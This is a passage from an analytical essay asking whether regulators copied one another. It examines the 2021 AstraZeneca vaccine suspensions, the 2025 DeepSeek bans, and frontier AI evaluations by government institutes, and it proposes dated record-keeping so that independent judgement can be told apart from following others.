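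Up to this point Italy fits a cascade well, since its agency had looked at its own evidence and kept the vaccine in use while it decided alone. But its officials did not say that Germany had convinced them. AIFA's director, Nicola Magrini, told La Repubblica that the suspension was "a political choice", and its president, Giorgio Palù, said a day later that there was no danger. An Italian official told Horowitz and Mueller that Speranza had warned Draghi of unbearable public pressure if Italy alone used a vaccine that others considered too dangerous. That warning expresses fear of standing alone, but Speranza may also have concluded from the call that Germany had found something serious, in which case both motives were at work.

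France changed its position just as quickly. Its health minister, Olivier Véran, had seen "no reason to suspend" only days earlier, and afterwards told parliament that France had to listen to the other European countries. Spain had found a case of thrombosis the previous weekend. Its health minister, quoted in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022), said the rare cases had prompted Spain to join the other countries. TIME quoted Anna Durbin, a professor of international health, who called the suspensions a "domino effect" and thought no country wanted to be the one that had failed to act.

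Following Germany could be reasonable, because Germany had found a real signal. The safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published its opinion on 18 March, and the Belgian medicines agency AFMPS reproduced its figures. The committee would have expected 1.35 cases of the brain clot among vaccinated people under 50 but had reports of 12. A government that read the German statement and found the cases alarming was responding to shared evidence. A government that only counted how many neighbours had stopped was closer to a cascade, since many of those neighbours had no evidence of their own.

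Jain and Lorgelly, who relied on media reports to identify the suspensions, found that 9 of the 28 countries they studied never paused the vaccine. Britain, which they did not include, also kept using it. The countries that paused were richer on average and scored higher on an index of democracy. In a cascade among equal bodies, who follows depends on the order of decisions, so wealth should make no difference. Rich countries may have found it easier to obtain other vaccines, and elected ministers may have feared voters' anger more, though the comparison is too small to establish either.

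Many regulators were also cautious about this vaccine before the first reports of clots. According to *‘Erring on the side of rare events’?*, ten European countries had restricted its use in people over 65 because there was too little trial data, although the EMA recommended it for that age group. Regulators who share such a low threshold for restricting a vaccine will often reach the same verdict without copying each other.

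### The reversal of March 2021

On 18 March the EMA's committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. *Planning and Organization of the COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, a comparison of eight countries, records that Romania, France, Germany and Italy resumed vaccination the next day, Spain on 24 March and Sweden on 25 March. One public statement apparently ended most of the suspensions within a week, which resembles the fragility the theory predicts.

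However, the governments had planned it that way. Italy had suspended the vaccine until the EMA ruled, and Germany until the EMA had finished its evaluation. When a government announces in advance what will end a suspension, we can infer little from a quick end about how firmly it held its view. The EMA's opinion was also substantial evidence, as it drew on reports from vaccination campaigns that had reached about 20 million people and came from the agency that coordinates European drug regulation.

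The EMA had offered smaller reassurances earlier, with little effect. By 11 March it had stated that clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population. On 16 March its executive director, Emer Cooke, said there was no indication that the vaccine had caused the clots. Sweden suspended the vaccine the same day, and none of the seven suspending countries in the comparison resumed before the full opinion. If the suspensions had been a cascade based on one or two findings, some of these statements might have ended it, but they would not have helped a minister who feared blame and needed an authority to declare the matter settled.

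After the opinion, governments that had suspended the vaccine together made different decisions. Cooke emphasised that each country now had to decide for itself, according to RAPS, a news service for regulatory specialists. Denmark extended its pause on 25 March and dropped the vaccine in April. The Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* cites a possible link to the rare clots, an epidemic under control and the availability of other vaccines. A needless suspension would therefore do less harm in Denmark than in a country with many infections and few alternatives, so Denmark's threshold for suspending was lower. Twelve of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study restricted the vaccine for younger people from the second week of April, after the EMA had concluded that the clots were a very rare side effect.

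Precaution therefore best explains the Danish decision, and new findings best explain the German one. Fear of standing alone best explains most of what Italian and French officials said and did. Some governments may still have taken part in a cascade in the strict sense. Pugh and colleagues complain that governments were not transparent about how they reached these decisions, and a minister who sincerely inferred from Germany's suspension that the vaccine was dangerous would have acted in public much like one who wanted political cover.

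### The DeepSeek restrictions

DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular in late January 2025, and governments began restricting it within days. The table combines dates and reasons from Christakis and Raj, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), and a Reuters list in Insurance Journal (2026).

| Date in 2025 | Authority | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority | No processing of Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about the use of personal data |
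| 3 February | Taiwan's government | Ban in government departments | Security, censorship and data reaching China |
| 4 February | Australia's government | Ban on government devices | "Unacceptable risk" to national security |
| Mid-February | South Korea's data protection authority | No new downloads until late April | The company admitted neglecting some privacy rules |
| July | Czech government | Ban in public administration | Data security |
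| Late July | Dutch government | Ban for civil servants | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes |

These authorities objected to how the service handled data, and none was judging whether the model itself was dangerous. Italy applied European privacy law to everyone in the country, whereas Taiwan and Australia were protecting government information, and it is hard for one body to copy another's answer to a different question.

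The governments also had the same evidence from the start. According to DeepSeek's privacy policy, quoted in GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*, the company stores the information it collects on servers in China. Any official could have read that before Italy acted. AFP's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* reports that Taiwan objected to DeepSeek as a Chinese product that could endanger national security, and Taiwan did not need an Italian ruling to know where the company was based. Australia announced its ban a day after Taiwan. It could have copied Taiwan, but the timing is also consistent with both governments having worked on the same problem since January.

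Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek on the basis of its own inquiry. It sent the company questions on 28 January, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then found that the app had disappeared from Italian app stores but that the website still worked. It imposed the ban two days after its first letter. It had also temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, before any other Western regulator, so it was evidently willing to act alone.

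The other European data protection authorities investigated DeepSeek themselves, which bodies in a cascade have no reason to do. The Irish authority sent DeepSeek questions on 29 January, before the Italian ban. The French authority announced its own questions on 30 January, the Dutch one opened an investigation at the end of the month, and the Greek one followed on 6 February. Some may have looked into DeepSeek because Italy had drawn attention to it. But if they had regarded the Italian verdict as stronger evidence than anything they could find themselves, they could have copied it without investigating.

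Political alignment explains part of the pattern. Christakis and Raj observe that bans on using DeepSeek on government devices spread across allied democracies. In Russia, by contrast, President Putin instructed the country's largest bank in early February to work with Chinese researchers on AI. The Dutch ban for civil servants followed a general policy on certain countries. India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, which suggests a general worry about confidential documents rather than a judgement on one company.

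The closest thing to a test of fragility came from South Korea, where the data protection authority let downloads resume at the end of April, after the company had cooperated. That was a public sign that at least some of the problems were fixable, yet the Czech and Dutch bans came three months later, and Italy's was still in force in January 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Korean privacy rules have little to do with spying. Still, no public evidence suggests that any of these authorities had reassuring evidence and disregarded it, so common concerns and existing policies are enough to explain the restrictions.

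### Frontier models

None of the episodes of frontier testing described earlier, from the joint tests of 2024 to the disputes of 2026, is a documented cascade among oversight bodies. In these episodes, no institute reported that another body's verdict had led it to conclude the opposite of what its own tests indicated. The US-first request of 2026 would have created the sequence a cascade requires, but there is no public account of what American testers concluded about the models in question, or of whether the British learned of it.

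The lack of a documented cascade is weak evidence that none has happened. A reader of official publications would probably miss one, and the largest collections of evaluations serve other purposes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 211 adverse findings and looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had responded, but they did not look for influence between evaluators.

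Their results do show how few verdicts there are to compare. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. One binding action cannot form a run of verdicts. Clearances might, but they are usually tacit and undocumented, so even a reader with all the reports would have to guess which verdict each one implied.

A collection of reports also leaves out decisions not to test. If an institute assigned its specialists to another model after learning that an ally had found the first one harmless, it would have followed the ally's verdict without producing any document. Where testing is expensive, this may be the most common form of copying.

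To reconstruct the sequence, an outsider would need to know who tested first, what each body found, and when it heard about the others' results, but much of this is secret. Governments have security reasons to keep findings about dangerous capabilities private, and developers have commercial ones. Phone calls between institutes rarely become public. The Italian suspension is comparatively easy to analyse because newspapers reported a minister's call within a day and the agency's director publicly explained why he had acted.

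Even if governments published every verdict, the verdicts alone could not show whether two bodies agree because they share tools or because one follows the other. Two bodies with 70% accuracy and independent errors agree on 58% of models. If they share enough tools for their errors to have a correlation of 0.39, as those of the AI judges in Kohli's experiment did, they agree on 74%. They also agree on 74% if their errors are independent and the second body copies the first in 39% of the cases where they would have differed.

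### Records that would settle the matter

What the verdicts cannot show, each body could write down as it works. The most useful record is a dated conclusion from before any contact with another body about the model, including the test results and an estimate of the probability of danger. With it a later reader could tell what the body would have decided alone. The other records worth keeping are

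- the threshold, fixed before testing begins,
- the date on which staff first heard of another body's findings or verdict, and from whom, including remarks by the developer,
- every later change to the estimate or the verdict, with the reason, and
- any decision not to test a model, or to stop early, with the reason.

A body's estimate matters as much as its verdict. Suppose a body with a 50% threshold records an estimate of 30% before contact with other bodies and 70% after hearing that two of them have restricted the model, and then restricts it too. If it has no new test results, the entries show a cascade. If its estimate stays at 30% and it restricts the model anyway, the reason is pressure or fear of standing alone. If its estimate rises because the others sent their test results, it has learned from shared evidence. One complete set of entries could therefore show why a body agreed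 with the others, which hundreds of verdicts without estimates could not.

Such records would contain sensitive details, but a government need not publish them immediately. An auditor with security clearance could compare the records of several institutes, or the institutes could release them once newer models had made the findings harmless. A body embarrassed by having deferred to others might be tempted to rewrite its first estimate and backdate it. Giving a coordinator a sealed copy on the day the estimate is written would prevent that.

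The German vaccine regulator came close to this standard in public. On 11 March 2021 it set out what it knew, what it concluded and why it disagreed with Denmark, and four days later it identified the new cases that had changed its mind.
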